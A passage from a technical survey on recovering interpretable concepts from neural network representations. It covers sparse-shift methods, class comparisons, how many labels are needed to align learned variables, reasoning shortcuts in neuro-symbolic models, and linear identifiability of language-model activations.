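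The rotation from the first section shows why this works. A change of 1 in size alone becomes a change of 0.8 in one blend and −0.6 in the other. If half the pairs differ only in size and half only in colour, each pair takes one change to describe in the true variables and two in the blends. A pair would take only one change in the blends if size and colour changed in the ratio 4 to 3, but Joshi and colleagues assume that the changes have a continuous distribution, which gives exact ratios like this zero probability. They also require the set of concepts that change to vary across pairs. If size and colour changed together in every pair, both descriptions would take two changes, so the true one would have no advantage. When these conditions hold, the method recovers, up to order and scale, the concepts that vary within pairs.

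Without the preference for few changes, the same data determine the concepts only up to an invertible linear map. Researchers often steer a language model by adding a direction to its activations. If the concepts are known only up to such a map, adding one learned direction may shift every varying concept, which violates restrictiveness.

Joshi and colleagues compared their method with linear probes trained on labels, using activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B. The scores are correlations between learned variables and concept labels, where 1 is perfect:

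| Data | Sparse shifts | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|
| Change of language in single words | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts in single words | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Biographies (Bias in Bios) | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The unlabelled method did better on simple word pairs, but the probes did better on the four real-world datasets, though only slightly on TruthfulQA. Probes have an advantage on this measure because they train on labels and the score is a correlation with labels. The measure is also closer to consistency than to restrictiveness, so a probe's perfect score on sycophancy is no evidence that adding its direction to the activations would change only sycophancy.

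### Comparing classes

People can also sort examples into classes without describing the concepts that distinguish them. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, ask which concepts can be determined by comparing such classes. In their example, sharks have the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and turtles have "shell" and "ocean". The theory assumes that the concepts are independent given the class and that the learned model has no more links between classes and concepts than the true model. It does not assume a particular family of distributions or require the 2n + 1 classes that some auxiliary-variable theorems need.

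For any two classes, the learned variables for concepts unique to one class do not depend on any concept of the other. Comparing sharks with turtles therefore separates "predator" and "sleek body", as a group, from "shell" and "ocean". It doesn't separate "predator" from "sleek body", since sharks have both and turtles have neither. Adding a class of sleek, harmless ocean fish would help, because "predator" would then belong to only one of the three classes, and the other two would together have all the remaining concepts. Zheng and colleagues call this condition structural diversity. If every class-dependent concept meets it for some set of classes, and the class distributions differ enough, each of those concepts is identifiable up to order and an invertible change of scale.

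When the full condition fails, the partial guarantee still applies to concepts that are unique to a class. The full condition fails, for example, for a set of dog breeds that all share features such as "barks" and "furry" and have no distinguishing ones. The theory also treats the class as a modulating label, so it is less well justified when the class is a labeler's report.

The method recovered the concepts better in simulations that met the condition than in simulations that did not. On photographs of clothing, it found variables that Zheng and colleagues interpret as sleeve length, torso length and shoulder width, though the evidence is their reading of the generated images. It separated concepts less well on face photographs, where the variable for age changed skin, eyes and face shape together, and the one for makeup combined lipstick, eye shadow and powder. The comparisons isolated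 a group of concepts related to each class but did not separate the concepts within it.

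## How many labels are needed once unlabelled data have done their part?

Auxiliary variables, or pairs that differ in unknown ways, can separate size from colour, but they don't show which learned variable is size. People then need labels only to work out the alignment map, which is a much smaller job than teaching a network what size is. Ten variables have 3.7 billion possible maps, and a yes-or-no answer can at best halve the list, so singling out one map takes at least 32 answers. Four pictures could be enough if someone answered one question about each of ten concepts for every picture, giving 40 answers.

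In practice labels contain errors, and networks separate the variables imperfectly. *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) calculates how many labels are sufficient when the errors are random. In its scheme, an encoder network first learns latent variables from data without concept labels, using a method that recovers them up to order and a change of scale. A small labelled set then determines the alignment map.

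The alternative is to train a network directly on the concept labels, but it may learn the wrong concept. If the labelled photographs come from Switzerland, for example, the network may learn to recognise cows partly by the mountains behind them. In the two-stage scheme, cows and mountains are separate variables before anyone supplies a label, and each concept can depend on only one variable.

The easiest case is naming two clusters that the unlabelled data have already separated. If one cluster contains the large figures and the other the small ones, one correct label is enough to name both. If each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a majority vote of five labels from one cluster gives the wrong names 0.9% of the time, and a vote of eleven does so 0.03% of the time. *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples When the Model Is Imperfect* describes this as the simplest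 and best understood case, but one that most real data don't fit.

### Regression and matching

The theory assumes that the encoder has fully succeeded, so that each concept is a function of exactly one of the learned variables z̃₁, …, z̃_d and no two concepts share a variable. A concept such as "large for a figure of that shape" doesn't qualify, because it depends on both size and shape. An appendix extends the theory to concepts that depend on a group of variables, but each group must still belong to a single concept.

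To find the variable for size, Fokkema and colleagues regress the size labels on all the learned variables at once:

size label = β₁z̃₁ + … + β_d z̃_d + noise

Only one coefficient should differ from zero. If the relation may be curved, each variable contributes p features, such as the pieces of a spline, and βⱼ becomes a group of p coefficients. The Group Lasso, a standard regression method, chooses the coefficients that minimise

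(1/n) Σ (label − prediction)² + λ√p (‖β₁‖ + … + ‖β_d‖)

where n is the number of labelled examples and ‖βⱼ‖ is the length of the j-th group. The second term penalises every group that isn't zero. Because the penalty is proportional to the length and not to its square, weak groups become exactly zero.

With one feature per variable and uncorrelated variables of variance 1, the method finds each coefficient by taking the learned variable's covariance with the labels and moving it towards zero by λ/2, stopping at zero. If the covariances are 0.15, −1.8 and −0.1 and λ is 0.4, the coefficients are 0, −1.6 and 0. Size therefore corresponds to z̃₂, and the minus sign means that larger figures have smaller values of z̃₂.

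Each concept has its own regression, so two concepts may end up with the same variable. The estimated lengths might be:

| | z̃₁ | z̃₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Colour | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If each concept were matched separately, both would go to z̃₁. A matching step instead chooses the one-to-one assignment with the highest total score. Assigning z̃₂ to size and z̃₁ to colour scores 1.5, while the opposite assignment scores 1.0. An efficient algorithm finds the best assignment without checking every possibility. However, the step always matches every concept to one of the encoder's outputs, even if the encoder has missed that concept entirely.

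### A sufficient number of labels

The main theorem bounds the error in the coefficients. Let σ be the standard deviation of the label noise and δ the acceptable probability of any mistake in the matching. If λ is large enough relative to σ, then for each concept, with probability at least 1 − δ/d, every group of coefficients has error at most cλ√p. The constant c depends on how strongly the learned variables may correlate.

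If the right variable's true coefficient is more than twice this bound, its estimate exceeds the bound. The wrong variables have true coefficients of zero, so their estimates do not exceed it. The largest estimate therefore identifies the right variable. The probability of a mistake on at least one of the d concepts is at most δ.

Solving for n gives the number of labelled examples that is sufficient for an accuracy of E:

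n ≥ 64c²σ² [p + √(8p log(d/δ)) + 8 log(d/δ)] / E²

Take ten concepts with one feature each, σ = 0.5, δ = 0.05, E = 1 and c = 4.43. The logarithm of 10/0.05 is 5.30, so the bracket is 1 + 6.51 + 42.39 = 49.90, and

n ≥ 64 × 19.61 × 0.25 × 49.90 ≈ 15,700

That is 15,700 examples with a value for all ten concepts, or 157,000 separate judgements. Even then, an accuracy of 1 guarantees the right match only if the true coefficient is above 2. Coefficients half as large would require four times as many examples. The number of concepts matters much less because it appears only inside a logarithm, so a hundred concepts would take about 21,800 examples.

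These numbers are far higher than the task seems to need. A learned variable with variance 1 has a correlation of 0.97 with the labels if its coefficient is 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. In a sample of 20, an unrelated variable typically has a correlation of about 0.23 with the labels by chance. Twenty labels would therefore nearly always be enough to tell the two variables apart. This is consistent with the theorem, because its number is enough even for the hardest case that meets its conditions, and most cases are easier.

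### The cost of correlated variables

Much of the excess comes from allowing for correlation. The theorem assumes that, for some number a greater than 1, no two learned variables have a correlation above 1/(14a) in the labelled examples. The constant is c = 1 + 24/(7(a − 1)), so tolerating more correlation takes more labels. For the case above, the trade-off is:

| a | Largest correlation allowed | c | Sufficient examples |
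|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.065 | 35.3 | 994,000 |
| 2 | 0.036 | 4.43 | 15,700 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 1.38 | 1,500 |
| No upper limit | 0 | 1 | 800 |

The allowed correlation is always below 0.072, and the number of examples grows without limit as a approaches 1. The assumption is even stricter when each variable has more than one feature. For eight features and a = 2, the correlation between different features of two variables can be at most 0.0045.

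The limit applies to correlations in the labelled sample, so small samples almost always exceed it. Even independent variables typically correlate by chance at about 0.23 in 20 examples and 0.1 in 100, and ten variables form 45 pairs that could exceed the limit. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for 20 or 100 randomly chosen examples, however well the encoder has separated the variables. People could instead label examples chosen so that the learned variables are nearly uncorrelated, but n would still have to satisfy the formula.

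The limit also fits badly with the scheme's purpose. Fokkema and colleagues criticise earlier methods for assuming that concepts are independent, and their own framework lets latent variables cause one another. Yet a limit of about 0.07 comes close to assuming independence, and many concepts of interest are more strongly correlated than that. Fokkema and colleagues also give a version that uses kernels instead of a fixed list of features. It allows any invertible relation between a variable and its concept, and its conditions on dependence are more abstract, but its guarantee holds only as the number of labels goes to infinity.

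Moderate correlations probably do much less harm than the theorem suggests. In ordinary regression, a correlation of r between two variables multiplies the sampling variance of each coefficient by 1/(1 − r²). This factor is 1.005 at a correlation of 0.07, 1.3 at 0.5 and 5.3 at 0.9. In simulations with 60 variables and 1,250 data points, Fokkema and colleagues found few matching errors even when the correlations were quite high, if λ was well chosen. The two variables become interchangeable only at a correlation of 1, and then no number of labels can distinguish them.

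### Twenty labels or a thousand

Fokkema and colleagues also tested the scheme on data with ten known latent variables, which a random invertible network turned into 20 observed numbers. Ten further numbers, the "actions", served as the auxiliary variable. The encoders trained on 800,000 examples without concept labels. One encoder was the iVAE. The other, the DMS-VAE, also favours models in which each action affects few latent variables. The table gives the results of the linear regression, averaged over 50 runs:

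| Labelled examples | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMS-VAE: concepts mismatched | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DMS-VAE: variance explained (R²) | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| iVAE: concepts mismatched | 56% | 41% | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| iVAE: variance explained (R²) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

A random assignment would mismatch 90% of the concepts. With the DMS-VAE, ten labelled examples were almost enough, and even five left only 25% mismatched. The iVAE required 1,000 to reach a similar accuracy.

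The iVAE probably separated the variables so poorly because of how the data were designed. The actions change only the averages of normally distributed latent variables, and in that case the iVAE theorem can't rule out blends of the variables. However, each latent variable depends on only two of the ten actions, and the DMS-VAE can make use of that.

Blended variables need more labels because the best match is closer in strength to the second best. If an encoder has rotated size and colour by 37 degrees, the coefficients for size are 0.8 and −0.6, which differ in magnitude by 0.2. At 44 degrees they are 0.72 and −0.69, which differ by only 0.025, and at 45 degrees neither variable is the better match. Sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, so finding the better match at 44 degrees takes about 64 times as many noisy labels as at 37.

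More labels also can't separate concepts that the encoder has mixed. With 10,000 labelled examples, every iVAE variable was matched to the right concept, but on average it explained only 28% of the variance in that concept. Replacing the linear regression with a small neural network raised this to 31%. A correct matching is therefore weak evidence that the learned variable captures the concept.

The results for small samples are somewhat optimistic, because Fokkema and colleagues tried eight values of λ and reported the best one for each sample size, whereas someone with only 20 labels would not know which value to use. But this choice can't explain the success with the DMS-VAE, because matching variables by their correlations with the labels, which requires no λ, also left no mismatches at 20 labels. On the iVAE's blended variables, this matching still got 14% of the concepts wrong with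 10,000 labels, whereas the regression got none wrong.

Another test used rendered images of objects. The concepts included the object's position, rotation, shape and colour, and the lighting and background. With 20 labelled images, the linear regression mismatched 24% of the concepts for the iVAE and 34% for an encoder called CITRIS-VAE. With 100, it mismatched none for the iVAE and 3% for CITRIS-VAE. The iVAE needed fewer labels here than on the artificial data, though both encoders needed more than the DMS-VAE had needed.

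Both encoders had also received a record of which latent variables someone had changed at each step, so the first stage was far from unsupervised. CITRIS-VAE finds the correct matching from that record, so Fokkema and colleagues had to shuffle its variables to create a matching problem.

### Noisy, coarse and missing labels

*Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* had already shown experimentally that small labelled sets can be useful. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 52,000 models on four image collections, with either 100 or 1,000 labelled pictures. A hundred pictures made up between 0.01% and 0.5% of a collection.

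In some experiments, the networks trained without labels, and the labels served only to choose the best of 36 versions of a method. Two standard disentanglement scores, calculated from 100 labelled pictures, usually ranked the models in much the same order as scores based on 10,000. A third score was less reliable because it required training classifiers on the labels. One collection contains 183 types of car, so 100 labels leave at least 83 types without an example.

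In the other experiments, an extra term in the training objective pushed the learned variables towards the labelled values. With 100 accurate labels, this gave the best result in 70.5% of trials. On one collection, Locatello and colleagues also tested networks trained on the labels alone, which did worse than both approaches.

Nie, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *An Improved Semi-Supervised VAE for Learning Disentangled Representations*, added another use for the labels. Their network learns to generate pictures from the labelled values as well as from its own estimates of them. This improved disentanglement in most comparisons. But they labelled between 1% and 2.5% of the pictures, which is more than 7,000 pictures for one of the collections.

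Locatello and colleagues also tested worse labels by reducing each factor to at most five values, giving each label a 10% chance of being random, or labelling only two of the factors. Neither the coarse nor the noisy labels did much harm. With 100 coarse or noisy labels, training on the labels still beat using them only for model selection in 64.8% and 67.5% of trials, respectively. With labels for only two factors, the two approaches did equally well. They recommend labelling more factors coarsely over labelling fewer factors precisely.

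A rough calculation shows why the coarse and noisy labels had so little effect. If 10% of the labels are random, their correlation with the true values falls from 1 to 0.9. The number of labels needed to detect a weak relation is inversely proportional to the square of that correlation, so about 23% more labels make up for the errors. Sorting evenly spread values into five equal bins leaves a correlation of 0.98, which requires only about 4% more labels, and even two bins, "large" and "small", need only a third more.

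If labelers answer yes-or-no questions wrongly with probability q, the number of labels needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2q)². This factor is 1.6 for an error rate of 10%, 6.3 for 30% and 100 for 45%. At 50%, the answers contain no information.

Noise has a similar effect in Fokkema and colleagues' formula, where n is proportional to σ². Doubling the noise in the worked case from 0.5 to 1 raises the sufficient number of examples from 15,700 to 62,600. Averaging four people's independent answers to each example halves σ, so a quarter as many examples are enough, but the total number of answers stays the same. All these calculations assume that errors are random. If people tend to make the same mistakes about the same pictures, collecting more labels won't correct them.

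In both studies the labels came from the data sets' own records of the latent variables rather than from human judgement. Locatello and colleagues argue that human labels are easy to collect through crowdsourcing, but acknowledge that their approach doesn't apply when people can't interpret the observations.

### Choosing the variable in advance

People can also avoid estimating an alignment map by choosing where to place a concept in the representation before training. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) did this in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* with a small network that compresses a colour into a point on a sphere in four or five dimensions and then reconstructs the colour from it. If an example is labelled "red", an extra term in the objective pulls its point towards a fixed direction, here the first axis. Another term keeps the points from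 crowding together, and training determines where the unlabelled colours go.

On average, only about 83 of the 96,064 training examples had the label, yet all 60 training runs produced the intended arrangement. Fraser and Wielopolski could then suppress red by removing the part of each point that lay in the chosen direction. In the run they picked for having the most selective effect, the reconstruction error for pure red rose from 0 to 0.28, slightly more than if the network had drawn mid-grey. Lime, cyan and purple did not change.

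A permanent version of the change was less precise. When Fraser and Wielopolski set the weights for the first axis to zero, the network lost cyan as well as red. The labels had pulled red towards one end of the axis but had not reserved the axis for red, so cyan, red's opposite, could end up at the other end. Adding terms that pushed all colours off the axis, while the labels pulled red back, solved the problem without more labels, but the results then varied more from run to run.

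The task was easier than the figure of 83 labels suggests. The training examples were repeated draws from a grid of only 512 colours, so each colour appeared about 188 times. A formula assigned the labels at random, with a probability that rose steeply with redness, and pure red alone received about 15 of them. Training also relied on human input beyond the labels. Fraser and Wielopolski could not find fixed weights that worked for the terms in the objective, so they watched the arrangement of colours develop and adjusted the weights by hand for different phases of training. They could do this because they knew what a good arrangement of colours looks like.

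Fraser and Wielopolski have not yet tried the method on language models. They think a larger share of examples could need labels there, because concepts in language may take up more dimensions of the latent space and have more curved shapes. They also point out that similarity in language depends on context and that the labels are subjective.

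## Which wrong concepts survive a given set of labels?

The labels in the last section gave the values of the concepts themselves. It is often easier to get the right answers to a task that depends on the concepts, and a rule that connects the concepts to the answers. For example, a recording of a human driver shows when the car stopped, and traffic law requires cars to stop for red lights and pedestrians. A neuro-symbolic predictor uses both the answers and the rule. Its neural network predicts the concepts "red light" and "pedestrian" from a camera image, a fixed logical rule turns them into "stop" or "go", and training adjusts the network until the answers are right. The concepts are latent variables because nobody labels them.

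*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes reasoning shortcuts, which are concept assignments that predict every task label correctly but have the wrong meaning. For example, if the rule is to stop for either pedestrians or red lights, a network that classifies pedestrians as red lights still stops at the right times. This is true even if the training data include every combination of lights and pedestrians. But if the network were reused in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would then drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

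### Counting the survivors

Let g be the true concept values for a picture, such as "pedestrian, no red light", and let α(g) be the values the network reports. The assignment α is then a table with one entry for each combination of true values. Marconato and colleagues assume that a picture determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the task label. They count the assignments that treat all pictures with the same concepts alike:

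N = Σ_α 1[rule(α(g)) = rule(g) for every g in the training data]

The sum runs over all the assignments the network can represent, and the bracket adds 1 for each one that gets every task label right. The intended assignment is always counted, so there are N − 1 shortcuts.

In the driving example, the label is "go" only when there is neither a pedestrian nor a red light, and "stop" for the other three combinations. A surviving assignment can map each of those three combinations to any of the three, so N = 3³ = 27, and 26 of these assignments are shortcuts.

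Extra information adds conditions that α must meet:

| Extra information | Condition on α |
|---|---|
| More tasks | ruleₜ(α(g)) = ruleₜ(g) for every task t and every g in the data |
| Concept labels | αᵢ(g) = gᵢ for every labelled concept i and labelled combination g |
| Reconstruction | α(g) ≠ α(g′) whenever g and g′ differ |

With several tasks, one set of concepts has to give the right answer to all of them. Concept labels fix entries of the table directly. Reconstruction also requires the network to redraw the picture from its concepts and separate style variables. This prevents two different combinations from sharing a description, but they can still swap descriptions.

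Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a survey of the subject, illustrate the effect of more tasks with handwritten digits. A network sees a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 assignments fit the sums. One of them reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Further tasks reduce the number:

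| Task labels | Surviving assignments |
|---|---|
| Sums | 60 |
| Sums, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| Sums and products | 4 |
| All three | 1 |

Contrary to the survey's description, sums and products together don't rule out every shortcut for these two examples, because swapping 5 with 4, or 3 with 2, changes neither the sum nor the product. More examples of the original task can also rule out the shortcuts. If the training data include 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, the first fixes the reading of 5, and the other sums then fix 4, 3 and 2.

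### A full count for two concepts

In one example, each figure is large or small and red or blue, and the task label is "odd" if exactly one of "large" and "red" is true. Large blue and small red figures are odd, and large red and small blue ones are even. All four kinds occur in the training data.

There are 4⁴ = 256 possible assignments. A surviving one can send each even figure to either even combination and each odd figure to either odd one, which leaves 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, give general formulas for this kind of count. If S_y combinations have the task label y, and people have supplied concept labels for ν_y of them, the number of survivors is

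Π_y S_y^(S_y − ν_y)

or, if distinct combinations must also get distinct descriptions,

Π_y (S_y − ν_y)!

The last column of the following table is for networks that read each concept from its own input with its own extractor:

| Combinations with concept labels | Any assignment | Distinct descriptions | Separate extractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| One | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Two (one even, one odd) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
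| Three | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| All four | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first column, each label fixes one entry of the table and halves the number of surviving assignments. In the second column, a label for large red figures also fixes the entry for small blue ones, because only one even description is left for them. The second label therefore has to come from an odd figure. If people label the small blue figures instead, two assignments still survive.

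With separate extractors, the network can't use a figure's colour to determine its size. The only shortcut left reverses both concepts, so that large figures count as small and red ones as blue. A single label, such as "this figure is large", rules out this shortcut.

Structure and labels can thus substitute for each other, and structure can replace more labels as the number of concepts grows. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no concepts and the task label records whether an odd number of them are true. Without further structure, people would have to label all 1,024 combinations to rule out every shortcut. With reconstruction, they would still have to label 1,022. With a separate extractor for each concept, 512 assignments fit the task labels (the ones that reverse an even number of concepts), and one fully labelled example rules out all but the intended one.

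However, separate extractors aren't always possible. In the driving example they would leave no shortcuts, but pedestrians and traffic lights appear in the same picture. Someone would first have to cut each object out of the picture, usually with an object detector, which makes its own mistakes.

A known rule also makes labels for a single concept more informative. If people record the size of all four kinds of figure, the rule and the task label determine the colour. Without a rule, size labels made a learned variable consistent with size but not restricted to it.

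The count leaves out networks that split probability among several assignments. For systems that reason with exact probabilities, Marconato and colleagues prove that, under the same assumptions, every such split is a mixture of the assignments counted here. If only the intended assignment survives, no such mixture is possible.

### How much concept labels helped

In Marconato and colleagues' experiments, trained networks usually learned shortcuts that the count shows are possible. They tested three neuro-symbolic systems: DeepProbLog, which adds up the probabilities of all concept combinations that fit the rule; Semantic Loss, which penalises a network for breaking the rule; and Logic Tensor Networks, which use degrees of truth. For each system, they used data with every combination of concepts to train 30 networks that fitted the task labels almost perfectly. Every network learned a shortcut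 on a three-concept version of the odd-or-even task, and between 83% and 100% learned one when adding two digits. When they forced the networks to read each concept separately, no network learned a shortcut.

Separate reading was not enough on a harder version of the addition task. Here the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, all with two even digits or two odd ones, which lets a network exchange even digits for odd ones without getting any sum wrong. The table shows how well the networks recognised the digits, as an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 100 at best:

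| Added to the task labels | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Concept labels and entropy term | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| Concept labels, entropy term and reconstruction | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

The entropy term rewards a network for using all the digits equally often. Without concept labels, neither the entropy term nor reconstruction helped the first two systems, though the entropy term alone raised the third to 53.9. Concept labels did little by themselves, but the combination was very effective for two of the three systems.

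The third test used real dashcam pictures with 21 concepts and four possible actions. Concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5, while its action score fell from 71.4 to 68.2. A network trained on the concept labels alone scored 60.3 on the concepts, so the remaining errors are probably not all shortcuts. Some came from the labels themselves, because in many pictures where the correct action was a left turn, the concepts needed to justify the turn were marked as absent.

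Marconato and colleagues conclude from their formulas that ruling out every shortcut takes many concept labels, and that the number needed grows in proportion to the number of possible combinations of concept values. The number of combinations doubles with each added yes-or-no concept. This is a worst case, which assumes the network can treat each combination as unrelated to the others.

### One labelled example per concept

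The formulas are too optimistic in treating a labelled combination as settled for every picture that shows it. A flexible network could memorise the labelled picture and misread the rest. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) addresses this by making the network classify new pictures by their similarity to labelled ones.

Their network turns each input into a point e. For each concept value c, such as the digit 4, it averages the points of the labelled examples to get a prototype m_c. The probability that a new input has the value c is

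p(c | x) = exp(−‖e − m_c‖²) / Σ_c′ exp(−‖e − m_c′‖²)

If the squared distances to two prototypes are 1 and 3, the nearer one gets a probability of 88%. Training on the task labels moves the points so that the rule gives the right answers. Because each concept's probability depends on distance, a labelled example also influences which concepts the network assigns to the unlabelled inputs around it.

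The method's guarantee assumes that all inputs with the same concept value lie closest to the same prototype. That prototype may still have the wrong name, but one labelled example corrects the name for the whole cluster. One labelled example per concept value therefore rules out as many shortcuts as labelling every occurrence would.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared prototypes with ordinary networks that had first trained on the same labelled examples and more than 150 altered copies of them. The dashcam test was an exception, with 126 labelled pictures and no altered copies. These are the concept F1 scores for DeepProbLog, in percent:

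| Task | No concept labels | Training on labelled examples first | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even and odd digits | 4 | 55 | 96 |
| Patterns of coloured shapes | 25 | 91 | 94 |
| Dashcam pictures | 8 | 5 | 16 |

On the first two tasks, one labelled example per concept value was nearly enough. For the coloured shapes, the labels explain most of this result, because ordinary training on them did almost as well. Andolfi and Giunchiglia say this is because the examples of each shape and colour look so alike.

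The dashcam pictures are a better test of the clustering assumption, since things that count as an "obstacle", for example, can look very different. Labeling the 126 pictures took 2,646 yes-or-no answers, yet the score reached only 16%, against a baseline of 8%, with a standard deviation of 15 points between runs. That baseline is far below the 39.4 in the 2023 experiments, so the two sets of dashcam scores aren't comparable. Prototypes did make the network use a wider range of concept combinations.

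When a concept value has no labelled example, the method places its prototype at random near the average of the known ones and relies on the task labels to move the inputs into place. On the coloured shapes, the score fell from 94% to 65% with one concept value unlabelled and to 42% with two, so the rule and the neighbouring concepts made up for only part of the missing labels. A related problem arises when rival concepts agree on every case that people can label.

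### Choosing what to label

A label is most useful where the surviving assignments differ. In the second column of the table for two concepts, once people have labelled the large red figures, all the surviving assignments match on the small blue figures but differ on both kinds of odd figure. Someone who could list the surviving assignments would know which figures to ask people to label next.

For larger problems, Marconato and colleagues' bears method approximates such a list by training five to ten networks on the same task and rewarding them for solving it with different concepts. One network may classify pedestrians as red lights and another may classify red lights as pedestrians, but both have to recognise green lights. The networks' average prediction is then uncertain only about pedestrians and red lights, and people label those. In experiments, this took fewer labels than asking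 people about the concepts a single network was uncertain of, because single networks tend to be confident even about concepts they misclassify. Agreement among the networks doesn't prove that a concept is right, though, because there may be a shortcut that none of them learned.

Averaging works only if the predictor can represent concepts jointly. For an odd figure, the surviving descriptions are "large and blue" and "small and red". A network that represents this uncertainty as a 50% chance of "large" and an independent 50% chance of "red" gives each of the four combinations a 25% chance. It therefore gets the task label right only half the time, and training would push it back towards false confidence. A newer method, NeSyDM, avoids this with a single diffusion model that fills in the concepts step by step, so later ones can depend on earlier ones. Its uncertainty estimates were at least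 as accurate as those of bears.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives an algorithm that checks exactly whether the rules leave only the intended assignment. If they don't, a repair procedure adds constraints one at a time, in at most as many rounds as there are shortcuts. A concept label can serve as one of these constraints. But finding the smallest sufficient set of constraints is NP-hard, so no method can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP.

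They also show that a quick check for exchanges of two concept values can miss shortcuts. If exchanging two values turns one surviving assignment into another, there is a shortcut, but a shortcut can also exist without any such exchange. In rock, paper, scissors, exchanging any two hands changes who wins, but reading rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock leaves every result the same. Three assignments survive, and one labelled hand is enough to choose between them.

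### When the model also learns the rule

So far the rule has been fixed. Many concept-based models learn it together with the concepts, so errors in one can compensate for errors in the other. In the example with large and red figures, 16 assignments fit the task labels under the fixed rule. If the model can choose any rule, 168 combinations of assignment and rule fit them. Only eight of these have the intended meaning, even counting those that swap the two concepts or reverse "yes" and "no". Separate extractors again help a great deal, leaving four combinations, all with the intended meaning apart from possible reversals.

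*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) calls the other pairs of concepts and rule joint reasoning shortcuts. For predicting whether the sum of two digits from 0 to 4 is odd, it reports 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the model learns the rule. It also proves, under assumptions similar to those of the earlier count, that if there are no joint shortcuts, every model that fits the data perfectly has the intended concepts and rule.

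*Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) distinguishes between shortcuts that a symmetry permits, those that an architecture can realise, and those that training selects. In Bortolotti and colleagues' experiments, training tended to select simple ones. With all ten digits, two of the systems predicted the task label with F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.99 but scored only 0.07 on the digits. They used about two of the ten concept values, which is enough to tell odd from even. No alignment map can separate digits that a network has merged in this way.

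Even complete concept labels didn't solve the problem when some combinations were missing. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a model on pairs of digits that were both odd, both even, or odd then even, and tested it on pairs that were even then odd. A model can fit the training data by coding odd as 1 and even as 0 and subtracting the second code from the first, but that gives −1 on the test pairs. The F1 scores on those pairs were:

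| Training signal besides the task labels | F1 on the missing combination |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01 |
| True concept values with their task labels, to teach the rule | 0.01 |
| Labels for all concepts | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 |

The network learned to read the digits from the concept labels, but these labels did not determine the rule's correct output for an even digit followed by an odd one. With both kinds of supervision, the predictions were almost perfect, but the learned rule scored only 0.69 when tested separately on the true digits of those pairs.

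## Does a probe fitted to labelled examples pick out one concept?

Researchers usually fit probes to networks already trained for another purpose. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from a huge amount of text without concept labels. A researcher can then record its activations on a few hundred labelled examples and fit a linear probe to them. Whether the probe captures the intended concept depends on how much the earlier training, called pretraining, has determined about the activations, and on what the labels add.

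### What pretraining determines

Many networks turn an input x into a list of M numbers f(x) and each possible answer y into another list g(y), and then compare the two:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. In a language model, x is the text so far, y is the next token and f(x) is the activations just before the output layer. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that if two such models, with activations f and f′, always give the same probabilities, then f′(x) = A f(x) for some invertible matrix A. The result covers GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT.

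The proof uses the same trick as the auxiliary-variable theorem. The sum in the denominator is the same for every answer, so it disappears from the ratio of two answers' probabilities:

log [p(y₁ | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = (g(y₁) − g(y₀)) · f(x)

Both models must give the same value for the left side. M pairs of answers give M equations, which determine f′(x) from f(x) if the differences between the g vectors are linearly independent in each model. Linear independence requires at least M + 1 possible answers. A classifier with ten classes and 512 activations doesn't have enough, but a language model with 4,096 activations and tens of thousands of tokens does. The argument doesn't require x to be continuous, so it applies to text, unlike the auxiliary-variable theorem.

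Suppose one network represents a figure of size 1.2 and colour 0.5 as (1.2, 0.5), and some answer has g = (2, 1). The answer's score is 2 × 1.2 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.9. A second network represents the same figure as (size + colour, colour) = (1.7, 0.5) and has g = (2, −1) for the same answer. The score is again 2 × 1.7 − 1 × 0.5 = 2.9. A linear probe can recover size from either network, with weights (1, 0) in the first and (1, −1) in the second.

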